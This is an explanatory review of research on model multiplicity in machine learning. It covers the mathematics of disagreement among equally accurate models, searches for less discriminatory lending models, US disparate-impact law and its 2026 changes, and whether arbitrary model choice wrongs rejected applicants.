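# Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas on model multiplicity

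## What is model multiplicity, and do more accurate models disagree less?

Model multiplicity occurs when several models for one prediction task are equally accurate but differ in their internals or their predictions. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan can usually build many such models, and it has to pick one. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) asked how the bank should pick, and what it could then tell a rejected applicant whom another, equally accurate model would have approved. Emily Black was at Carnegie Mellon University at the time, Manish Raghavan at Harvard and Solon Barocas at Microsoft Research. They presented the paper in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Much of their argument depends on whether models converge on the same answers as they become more accurate.

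Black and colleagues study classifiers. A classifier takes facts about a case (income, debts, past repayments) and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, here "will repay" or "will default". The boundary between the classes is its decision surface. Its accuracy is the fraction of cases it gets right. Developers can't measure accuracy on all future applicants, so they estimate it on the data they have. Black and colleagues treat two models as equally accurate when the difference has no practical meaning, as between 97.8989% and 97.8990%. They accept that the size of a negligible difference depends on the use. The models that are equally accurate in this sense for a given task form its Rashomon set.

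Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. This can happen because the models make different mistakes. If two models each misjudge 10 of 100 applicants, they may misjudge the same ten and agree about everyone. But if they have no mistakes in common, they give opposite predictions for twenty applicants.

Procedural multiplicity means that equally accurate models reach their predictions in different ways. The paper's example is a pair of credit-scoring models, built by Christopher Anders and colleagues, that make the same predictions although one relies on gender and the other on income and tax payments. Strictly speaking, predictive multiplicity is a special case of procedural multiplicity, because models that make different predictions must have different decision surfaces. Black, Raghavan and Barocas therefore reserve the word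 "procedural" for models whose predictions agree on all the available data. Models with different decision surfaces must still disagree about some conceivable applicant, but the developer will not see the disagreement if the data contain no such applicant.

The paper also distinguishes aggregate from individual effects. Aggregate effects are differences in the properties of a whole model, such as its approval rates for different demographic groups. Individual effects are differences in the prediction a person receives, or in the explanation for the same prediction. A lender could replace one model with another without changing any group's approval rate and still reverse the decisions for thousands of applicants.

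A different choice at almost any step in building a model can produce an equally accurate alternative. Developers choose the input features, the people whose records go into the training data, the type of model (linear, random forest, neural network) and the random numbers from which training starts. These choices are open-ended, though budgets limit them. Black and colleagues start their analysis after developers have chosen what to predict, so they exclude contestable decisions such as a bank's choice to equate creditworthiness with not defaulting. They call many of the later choices arbitrary, meaning that developers make them without thought or without knowing that there is a choice. They use "random" for selections that someone has deliberately left to chance.

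### Origins of the idea

The phenomenon's best-known name, the Rashomon effect, comes from the statistician Leo Breiman (2001). He took it from *Rashomon*, a film in which four people give very different accounts of one incident. Picking the best five predictors out of 30 means comparing about 140,000 regressions, and many of them generally come within 1% of the lowest error, each with its own list of important variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. The worry at that stage was that if several equations fit equally well, a scientist cannot tell from any one of them how nature works.

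In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) shifted the focus to the people models make predictions about, and introduced two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer swapped the chosen model for a single competitor. They calculated both on a well-known data set of criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to examine the COMPAS risk score. Allowing competitors to be up to 1% less accurate than the best linear model, they found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of more than 17%.

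A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in production-grade deep learning, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only details that left ordinary test scores unchanged, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, such as testing the systems on particular subgroups or on data that differed from the training data, and found that the retrained versions behaved differently. This variation distinguishes underspecification from the more familiar problem of a model learning the wrong thing from bad data, where one would expect every version to fail in much the same way.

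Black and colleagues built on this work. They discussed procedural multiplicity alongside predictive multiplicity, connected the two to discrimination and credit law, and proposed a procedure for selecting a model. In an appendix, they worked out how disagreement relates to accuracy.

### The mathematics of disagreement

Suppose a developer can draw models at random from the Rashomon set, say by retraining with new seeds, and that all of them have the same error rate, L∗. The appendix measures predictive multiplicity by the expected pairwise disagreement, I, which is the probability that two randomly drawn models give a randomly drawn person different predictions. If 70% of the models approve a particular applicant, two random models disagree about that applicant with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. I is the average of these probabilities over everyone.

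Theorem A.1 puts a ceiling on disagreement:

I ≤ 2L∗

With two classes, two models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Each model errs on a share L∗ of people, so disagreement is highest, at 2L∗, when their errors do not overlap, as with the two separate groups of ten. Marx and colleagues had already proved a similar bound, in which discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error plus the permitted gap in accuracy. These bounds are very high for hard tasks. With an error rate of 30%, which would not be unusual in predicting human behaviour, two models could disagree about as many as 60% of people.

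Theorem A.2 explains why people expect good models to agree. It brings in the Bayes-optimal model, which always predicts the likelier outcome given everything that the features reveal. Even this model makes mistakes, because people with identical records do not all behave alike, and its error rate is the Bayes risk, R. The theorem is:

I ≤ (L∗ − R)/c

Here c measures how predictable people are. Every person's probability of repayment must be more than c away from one half. Consider someone who repays with probability 0.7. Predicting repayment is wrong 30% of the time and predicting default 70% of the time, so departing from the optimal prediction raises the expected error by 0.4, twice the distance between 0.7 and one half. Every departure therefore adds at least 2c. A model with little excess error can depart from the optimal predictions for only a small share of people, so two such models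 can disagree with each other about only a small share.

So the intuition that more accurate models disagree less is right in the limit. Before the limit, the bound on disagreement depends on c. With R = 0.10 and L∗ = 0.12, a margin of c = 0.2 keeps disagreement to 0.10 or less. If some people's outcomes are closer to coin flips and c is only 0.05, the bound rises to 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 that Theorem A.1 already guarantees. Black and colleagues think that real models are far enough from the Bayes risk for plenty of multiplicity to be possible.

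They then turn to variance. Let the mode predictor be the combined model that gives each person the majority prediction of the set (the authors later recommend it as one remedy). The variance, V, is the probability that a random model departs from that majority on a random person. Theorem A.3 ties the two quantities together:

V/2 ≤ I ≤ 2V

For the applicant whom 70% of models approve, the variance is 0.3 and the disagreement is 0.42. The lower bound is looser than it needs to be. With two classes, if a share v of the models departs from the majority, disagreement is 2v(1 − v), which is at least v because v cannot exceed one half. I therefore always lies between V and 2V in the two-class case.

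Because of this link, accuracy and multiplicity can rise together. Besides unavoidable noise, error comes from bias, where the majority prediction departs from the optimum, and from variance, where single models scatter around the majority. A simple model such as a straight line tends to have high bias and low variance, and a more flexible one the reverse. Suppose that, on a task without noise, a simple method returns the same model on every run and that this model misjudges 20% of people. Its disagreement is zero. A flexible method misjudges only 10%, but a new random 10% on each run. Switching to it raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and disagreement from zero to 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Corollary A.4 states the general result that reducing error by lowering bias and raising variance can increase predictive multiplicity. An improvement that lowers variance, such as more training data, should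 reduce it.

The appendix ends with a sharper bound, Theorem A.5, I ≤ 2[L∗ − R(1 − 2B)], which fails as stated if B is what the proof takes it to be, the share of people on whom the mode predictor and the Bayes-optimal model differ. Suppose that everyone repays with probability 0.6 and that each model rejects a random 30% of people. Then R = 0.40, L∗ = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, B = 0 and I = 0.42, but the bound is 2 × (0.46 − 0.40) = 0.12. The error is in the first line of the proof, which adapts a formula from Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Domingos weights the noise by a random model's agreement with the Bayes-optimal model, but the proof uses the mode predictor's agreement instead. The earlier theorems do not depend on this step.

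### Tests of the complexity argument

Corollary A.4 establishes a possibility, and how often it comes true is an empirical matter. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, checked it on medical images. They trained a smaller and a larger version of the same neural network (5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters), 50 times each, on five data sets. Here is what changed with the larger network:

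| Data set | Change in mean accuracy (percentage points) | Change in share of images on which all 50 models agree (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| OCT scans | +4.4 | +9.9 |
| X-rays | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | +4.4 | +12.8 |

Where the larger network was clearly more accurate, its copies agreed more. Elsewhere, overall agreement barely changed, although the level of agreement did change for some individual cases, including 13.4% of the X-ray images. This is evidence against reading the corollary as a rule that greater complexity increases disagreement, but it does not refute the corollary. Both networks were already very flexible, so the results leave out the comparison that Black and colleagues mainly had in mind. Going from a linear model to a deep network is a much bigger step than going from one deep network to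 a larger one.

A theoretical result suggests the same. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied regression, where models predict a number, and measured disagreement D as the expected squared difference between the predictions of two independently trained models. They started from the fact that averaging two models' predictions gives a squared error equal to the mean of the two models' squared errors minus D/4. For example, if two models each have an error of 0.20 and their average has an error of 0.19, D must be 0.04. So when averaging would hardly reduce the error, the models must already nearly agree, even if both are inaccurate.

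From this they proved that developers can push disagreement towards zero by increasing an ordinary setting of the training method. In stacking, which fits a regression to the outputs of k separately trained models, expected disagreement is at most four times the drop in error from doubling k. In gradient boosting, which adds small models one after another, disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds. Similar bounds hold for regression trees as they grow deeper, and for neural networks as they grow larger, provided that training comes close to the best network of the given size.

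This finding that larger models end up agreeing more is compatible with Corollary A.4, because the corollary is only about what can happen and the two results measure different things. Eaton and colleagues bound differences between numerical scores, while a bank turns scores into yes or no decisions. If the cut-off is 0.50, two models that score an applicant at 0.49 and 0.51 almost agree on the score but reach opposite decisions. Together, the theory and the experiments suggest that how a developer gains accuracy matters more than the gain itself.

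### Wider definitions and newer measurements

The 2022 definition no longer covers the whole field. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme in *Systemizing Multiplicity*. About 35% of the papers dealt with predictive multiplicity, and only about 24% covered any form other than conflicting predictions or explanations. They found that most formal work compared models by their loss alone, and much of it was limited to one type of model or one fixed data set.

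In their own definition, a developer lists the performance measures that matter and sets a tolerance for each. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they are within tolerance on every one of these measures. They exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a set threshold on some further measure, which could be predictions, explanations, robustness, complexity or disparities between groups. The 2022 definition is roughly the case in which accuracy is the only performance measure listed.

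This test compares models in pairs, which creates a problem. With a tolerance of one point, a model at 90.9% accuracy matches models at 90.0% and 91.8%, but those two do not match each other. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) avoids this by counting every model within tolerance of the best. It applies the definition to models that many parties train together without pooling their data.

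How much models appear to disagree can depend heavily on the measure. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the study of multiplicity to forecasts over time and counts two forecasts as conflicting when they differ by more than half of the best model's typical error. On most data sets, at almost every point, at least one pair of near-optimal models conflicted, but any single pair conflicted at only about half of the points on average. A case counts as ambiguous if even one model disagrees with the others, so ambiguity can rise but not fall as models are added. The measure I averages over pairs, so it doesn't tend to rise with the number of models. In the loan example above, a hundred models that each reject a random 30% of people would make nearly everyone's prediction ambiguous, but I would stay at 0.42.

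Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured which random steps in training a neural network cause the disagreement. They tested three: the starting weights, the order in which the network sees the data, and dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. For each, they trained 100 networks with the other two held fixed. They then trained another 100 with all three varying. On three tabular data sets, the starting weights caused most of the disagreement, and varying all three produced about as much disagreement as varying the weights alone.

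The networks with different starting weights also varied more in accuracy, so fewer were close enough to the best to count as near-optimal. Those few still disagreed more than the larger sets that came from reshuffling the data or from dropout. The size of the sets cannot explain this gap, because adding models cannot reduce ambiguity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly concludes from predictions of reoffending that the overlap between the models' predictions matters, rather than the number of good models, and that disagreement may be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

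The three sources of randomness were much harder to tell apart on images. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Apicella and colleagues used one type of network for the tables and another for the images, so we can't tell from their experiment whether starting weights matter less on images because of the data or the architecture.

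## Can a developer choose a fairer model without losing accuracy, and does the law require it?

Equally accurate models can make different mistakes, so a developer has some choice over who suffers from them. Suppose that a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and that 60 applicants in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The lender has two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
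| Group A: wrongly approved / wrongly rejected | 10 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| Group B: wrongly approved / wrongly rejected | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Approval rate, group A | 70% | 60% |
| Approval rate, group B | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Each model wrongly approves ten people and wrongly rejects ten, so if the loans are all alike, the lender does equally well with either. But Model 1's wrong approvals are all in group A and its wrong rejections are all in group B, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is 30 points, compared with 10 under the other model.

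Black and colleagues conclude that developers can put accuracy first and still choose a fairer model. They apply the same reasoning to a model's inputs. If a lender objects to using postcodes because they stand in for race, some other set of features may predict repayment just as well. Their main evidence is *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy* by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), who reduced disparities with little or no loss of accuracy on real problems in criminal justice, housing and education. They also cite the hiring company HireVue, which requires its models to score demographic groups similarly and claims that this hardly affects accuracy.

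But a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to choose Model 2, and could unknowingly pick one of the least fair models in the Rashomon set. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in deep learning, applied to fairness.

Removing a sensitive feature may not make a model fairer, because the model can often make the same predictions without it. Experts and advocates have recommended that criminal risk assessment tools ignore nonviolent arrests, apparently expecting this to reduce racial disparities, but there is no guarantee that it will. A dishonest developer could start from the rejections it wants and look for a model that reproduces them from inputs that seem legitimate, making the model harder to challenge. Black, Raghavan and Barocas therefore want developers to specify the outcomes they seek, as part of a "meta-rule", instead of hoping that changing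 the inputs will produce them.

### How much of a gap can a developer remove?

In the example, a perfectly accurate model would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, leaving a gap of ten points. In *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) calculated how accurate a model can be before equalising approval rates requires a loss of accuracy. A less discriminatory algorithm, or LDA, is an alternative model that serves the same business need as well with a smaller disparity between groups. Each mistake in the example narrows the gap by at most one point, so closing it takes at least ten mistakes in 200 decisions. Some gap must therefore remain above 95% accuracy, but at 95% or below, the mistakes can always be distributed so that approval rates are equal, with no loss of accuracy.

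For instance, a model could wrongly reject eight people and wrongly approve three in group A, and wrongly reject two and wrongly approve seven in group B. It would approve 55% of each group and be 90% accurate. But it would reject 13% of the reliable borrowers in group A and only 4% of those in group B, so equal approval rates can come with unequal error rates. Laufer and colleagues think the ceiling will rarely matter in practice, because it only applies to models far more accurate than most real ones.

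No lender can place its mistakes like this, because it doesn't know who will repay. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied the more realistic case in which the lender knows only probabilities. They treated every possible set of yes-or-no decisions about the people in a data set as a model, and kept those whose expected accuracy was within a set tolerance of the Bayes-optimal model's. To find the fairest, they started with the optimal decisions and reversed those where the probability was closest to 50%, because these reversals reduced accuracy the least. They rejected people in the favoured group and approved people in the other until the gap closed or another reversal would have exceeded the tolerance.

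Eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on two data sets, German Credit and Heritage Health, and by slightly more than two points on Adult, a set of census records for predicting income. Models drawn at random from the same Rashomon sets were far less fair, which supports the warning about selecting on accuracy alone.

These losses of accuracy are small, but half a percentage point on the 184,308 Heritage Health records is about 920 extra mistakes, and whether that is negligible depends on the use. The method also counts models that no ordinary training procedure would produce, and it changes many individual decisions. When the gap closed on German Credit, the fairest model's predictions differed from the optimal predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

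Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether an LDA exists is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows all the probabilities, so no known method solves every case quickly. Dai and colleagues avoided this difficulty because they could reverse each person's decision separately, so every useful reversal within a group narrowed the gap by the same amount. Laufer and colleagues allowed a model to see only a person's features, so reversing one decision reverses it for everyone with those features, whatever their group. They also gave an efficient method for getting close to the best answer, so a firm has a weak excuse for not looking if it says the search was mathematically impossible.

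### Searching by retraining

The statistical problem is more serious. A lender has to choose its model before the applicants arrive, and the model that was fairest on past data may not be the fairest for them. Someone looking back can almost always find a model that would have been fairer.

Laufer and colleagues tested whether a very simple search would still help. They retrained ordinary models on random resamples of the training data or, for random forests, also with new random seeds. For each kind of model and search they built a pool of 10,000 models, drew up to 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, and measured it on another. They repeated the draws 2,000 times. On Adult, the chosen models compared with the average model as follows (an asterisk marks changes that went the same way in at least 95% of repetitions):

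| Model and search | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the choice was also the fairest on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.53* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.70* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.58* | +0.013* | 30% |
| Random forest, resampling | −0.96* | +0.012* | 37% |

Utility here is a weighted score that rewards correct approvals and penalises wrong ones. The random forests improved slightly in both fairness and utility, while logistic regression lost utility as its gap narrowed. None of the searches reliably reduced the gap on German Credit, a small data set with a tiny starting gap.

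This seems to conflict with the result from Dai and colleagues, who calculated that choosing the fairest of 40 random models could cut the German Credit gap by 46%, at a tolerance of two points. The difference probably comes partly from the scoring. Dai and colleagues treated estimated probabilities as the truth, which removes the effect of chance, and chance matters a lot with only 1,000 records. Laufer and colleagues scored each choice on people whom the search had not used, which is closer to what a lender faces.

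Sceptics have complained that the search for a less discriminatory model might never end. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) quote a financial services blog's objection that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed", and respond with a stopping rule. The developer first decides how large an expected reduction in disparity would justify training one more model. After each run, the developer calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from the next, by multiplying the largest possible improvement by the highest plausible chance of beating the best model so far. When this limit falls below the threshold, the developer can stop and use the calculation as evidence of having searched hard enough.

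The rule is conservative. After 60 models, its upper bound on the chance that the next model will be an improvement is about 11%, with 95% confidence. The average chance is about 1 in 61, since each of the 61 models is equally likely to be the best. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the rule generally required tens more models than necessary, and even more with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

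By about 60 models, each additional model brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent in every combination of data and method, and in several combinations the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. A short search was still worthwhile, because the largest and smallest gaps were often about 20 points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

Hays and colleagues spent only roughly $165 on computing to train about four million models. But they trained on samples of 3,000 records, and commercial lenders may have millions. Hays and colleagues expect larger samples to produce models that vary less and cost more to train, so a bank might gain less from each run. The guarantee also covers only further runs of the same training procedure. Better data or different features might still reduce the gap after retraining stops helping.

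### Disparate impact and the duty to search

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits it in lending, so lenders understand that they may not use these characteristics as model inputs. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

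A disparate impact case usually has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The defendant can then justify the practice by a business need. Even if the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same need with less disparity.

In 2022, the official commentary on ECOA applied this doctrine to credit. Black and colleagues treated accurate prediction of default as the business need. On that reading, Model 2 is a less discriminatory alternative to Model 1, and a lender that uses Model 1 risks liability even though that model is accurate and ignores group membership. Black and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the Act itself does not spell out disparate impact and that they relied on the official guidance.

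Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, arguing that the defendant should have to show, at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for LDAs before deployment. They reason that rejected applicants rarely have the data or money to build a rival model, while developers routinely compare candidate models and could compare disparities at the same time. In their view, a model can hardly be "necessary" if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one. They call the proposal novel in the longer law-review version, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), because no court had yet addressed the question.

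They find older support for this duty. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an employment case decided soon after the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial effect. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the alternative as something for the plaintiff to show, and Congress adopted that framework for employment in 1991. But some courts went on considering alternatives at the second step, one as late as 2006. The duty is therefore a plausible extension of the case law, but not a settled rule.

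Their practical example is Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers. The company agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. A fairly limited search then produced models with less disparate impact and comparable performance. Black, Koepke and colleagues say that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists, but they do not promise large reductions in disparate impact, because an accurate model leaves few mistakes to redistribute and nobody knows in advance which changes will help most.

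Cost is also in dispute. The court in *Lorillard* held that avoiding some extra administrative expense could not justify discrimination, but later courts have rejected alternatives that were too expensive. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department ruled out alternatives with "materially greater costs" in 2020 but accepted some increase in cost in 2023.

A search can also produce evidence that is used against the firm. Under the proposed duty, a company that found an LDA and did not use it would have to justify that decision. In Laufer and colleagues' experiment, the random forest that looked fairest beforehand was the fairest on new people in only 30% to 37% of searches. In the other cases, a plaintiff could point to a discarded model that would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore suggest judging a search by what the firm could know at the time. They would let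 the firm choose the model with the best results on its existing data, as long as those data resemble the people it will serve. A plaintiff could still object if, for example, the firm trained the model on data from one country and used it in another.

Reducing disparities could invite a claim of disparate treatment, especially if the developer uses group membership during training. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that multiplicity weakens this objection. If no single model is correct, nobody is entitled to the decision any particular model would have given, so choosing a less discriminatory model deprives nobody of a decision they were owed. The argument works best for retraining searches, where developers use group membership only to compare finished models. Dai and colleagues reduced disparities further by using group membership directly, and legal scholars disagree about how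 far a firm may do that.

An LDA can also harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose a lender gains as much from one good loan as it loses from one default, but defaulting hurts a borrower twice as much as a good loan helps. If a new model approves five more people in group B who will repay and five more who will default, the approval gap shrinks by ten points and the lender's profit stays the same, but group B as a whole is worse off. Laufer and colleagues prove that such cases exist and propose requiring an LDA to benefit consumers as well. This requirement makes the search only slightly harder.

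### Credit law since 2025

In credit, the legal pressure that the 2022 argument relied on has since weakened sharply. In 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include disparate-impact liability, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for ECOA's implementing rules, went further in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. It removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's online edition of those rules.

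The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the regulator had not taken this position in nearly 50 years. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change guts the agency's fair lending enforcement. The CFPB's summary of *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* describes the amendments as "clarifying the obligations imposed by the statute".

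According to another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the amendments take effect on 21 July 2026 and eliminate all references to disparate impact. So the regulator's guidance no longer indicates that a lender must prefer Model 2, and the paper's reading of ECOA has lost its main support. That reading now depends on the statute itself, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation.

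Disparate treatment is still illegal under the rule, including when a lender deliberately uses innocent-looking inputs to exclude a protected group, although an applicant would have to prove the intent. The rule applies only to ECOA. In employment, disparate impact is part of the statute that Congress amended in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it by reinterpreting a regulation. In housing, federal appeals courts were already applying the doctrine before the housing department issued its 2013 rule, as Black, Koepke and colleagues recount. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, so a mortgage lender may face a disparate impact claim under that Act that the CFPB no longer recognises under ECOA.

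The 2025 order makes federal agencies less likely to bring such cases. That leaves more of them to private plaintiffs, who Black, Koepke and colleagues think are least able to find a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). States can set their own requirements. Laufer and colleagues list New York's financial regulator, which issued a circular to insurers in July 2024, among the authorities that have told firms to look for LDAs while developing algorithms.

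## Is a rejection arbitrary if an equally accurate model would have approved the person?

Choosing the fairest of several accurate models changes how a lender treats groups, but each person it rejects can still ask why it used a model that rejects them. Black and colleagues argue that the lender can't answer this question by citing accuracy. If a single model were the most accurate, the lender could reasonably say that any model that approved this applicant would make more mistakes overall. But usually several models are equally accurate, so the lender can use accuracy to justify ruling out the worse models but not to justify choosing among the best ones. If one of those would have approved the applicant, the lender could have used it without losing any accuracy.

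They also make the stronger claim that for any person and any model, an equally accurate model exists that reverses the decision. In a footnote, they add that this is true in theory, and that whether a developer could reasonably find such a model depends on the developer's choices and on the person.

If any rule counts as a model, then for nearly everyone a model rejects, there is another model that is equally accurate on the same data set and approves them. If the rejected person would have repaid, approving them removes a mistake, and one new mistake elsewhere restores the original accuracy. If they would have defaulted, approving them adds a mistake, and correcting one of the model's other mistakes makes up for it. This works even for a person who is almost certain to default. But the model that approves such a person is just the old model with an exception written for them, and no lender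 would have built it. The complaint that a rejection is arbitrary is much more convincing when ordinary, competent development could have produced the model that approves the applicant.

### How many decisions depend on the choice of model?

In 2024, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues introduced a measure called self-consistency, which is the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on different data samples of equal size give a person the same prediction. An applicant whom 70% of models approve has a self-consistency of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Low self-consistency means the prediction depends heavily on which sample the developer happened to use.

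*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* extends the measure to any finite set of models. The study concerns RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. The researchers used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring systems. They collected 78 that were close to the best in accuracy and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random classified a person the same way about 91% of the time, and all 78 did so for nearly 70% of the people. Most of the others were close to the cut-off.

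The researchers also proved a tighter upper bound on disagreement than the 2L∗ in Black and colleagues' appendix. If a share e of the models misclassifies a person, two random models disagree about that person with probability 2e(1 − e). Average disagreement across people is highest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone, so for a large set of models with average error L it cannot exceed 2L(1 − L). At an error rate of 30%, the bound is 42% instead of 60%. The observed disagreement was only 9% because the models mostly misclassified the same people, even though they gave very different weights to the prisoners' characteristics.

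This is much less arbitrariness than earlier studies, including the one by Cooper and colleagues, found on benchmark data such as COMPAS. That may be partly because the researchers allowed fewer models. All 78 were scoring systems in which a worse record could never lower the predicted risk, and all had to treat groups similarly. A developer who also considered other types of model might find more people whose predictions depend on which model is chosen.

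A different prediction also matters less if a person makes the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission from the same features, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the score range. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it.

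Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the disagreement between the models did not lead to different admissions decisions.

The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point, but so few applicants got in that one point would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The admission rate in this group was about 4.0% when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The officers used the score only as a rough signal alongside essays and recommendations, and no score admitted or eliminated anyone automatically. The experiment doesn't show whether they ignored the scores or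 gave them weight while discounting small differences. Either way, it provides little evidence about a lender whose software turns a score directly into a refusal.

### Recourse under a different model

An applicant can have a complaint even if every equally accurate model would reject them, because they may lack recourse, the ability to obtain a better decision after a bad one. A lender might tell an applicant that earning $10,000 more would have been enough, and the applicant could try to do that and reapply. If the explanation instead depends on something the applicant can't change, they can't act on it.

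Researchers have mostly looked for the most useful explanation of a fixed model. Black and colleagues suggest instead choosing an equally accurate model that relies less on features people cannot change. Two models can differ in this way even if they make the same predictions about everyone in the data. If an applicant raises their income and reapplies, the two models may make different predictions about the new record.

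But the same flexibility gives the applicant another reason to object. Even if the lender correctly explains the easiest way to get approved under its model, another model with identical predictions might have offered an easier way. The lender has to explain why it chose the model that makes approval harder for this applicant to reach. It may not be able to satisfy everyone, since a model that rewards saving helps people with spare income, while one that rewards a long record of paying rent helps others.

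Recourse can also fail when the lender updates its model. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) point out that when good models disagree about someone, that person's prediction is also more likely to change at the next update. Someone could spend a year meeting the old model's conditions, then find that the new model has different ones. In hiring, people in this position also have trouble deciding which applications are worth the effort. Several studies reviewed in the paper found that this instability affects some demographic groups more than others.

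### Does an arbitrary choice of model wrong anyone?

Black and colleagues call a choice arbitrary only if it was unconsidered. A developer who leaves the software's random seed at its default has therefore chosen arbitrarily, even though the seed generates random numbers. A developer who finds several acceptable models, sees no reason to favour any of them and deliberately draws lots has chosen randomly. Black and colleagues quote the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, who write that "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned", and give the example of allocating public housing among equally needy applicants. People who lose such a draw get a reason for the procedure, though not a personal reason for losing.

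Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. They take "arbitrary" to mean that a lender's tool serves the lender's own aims badly, not that no rule constrains the decision, because an algorithm follows rules. But this would wrong applicants only if the lender owed it to them to pursue its own interests efficiently, which Creel and Hellman find an odd duty. A lender that turns away good borrowers loses money, but without some further fact it has not wronged them.

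The further fact could be a broken promise about the selection criteria, or a hidden reliance on race. It could also be that the decision is made in a setting such as criminal justice, where the stakes are high enough that decision makers have a duty to be accurate. So Creel and Hellman can agree that arbitrariness matters in prison risk scores. An ordinary lender choosing between two equally accurate models is not even arbitrary in their main sense, because both models serve its aims equally well.

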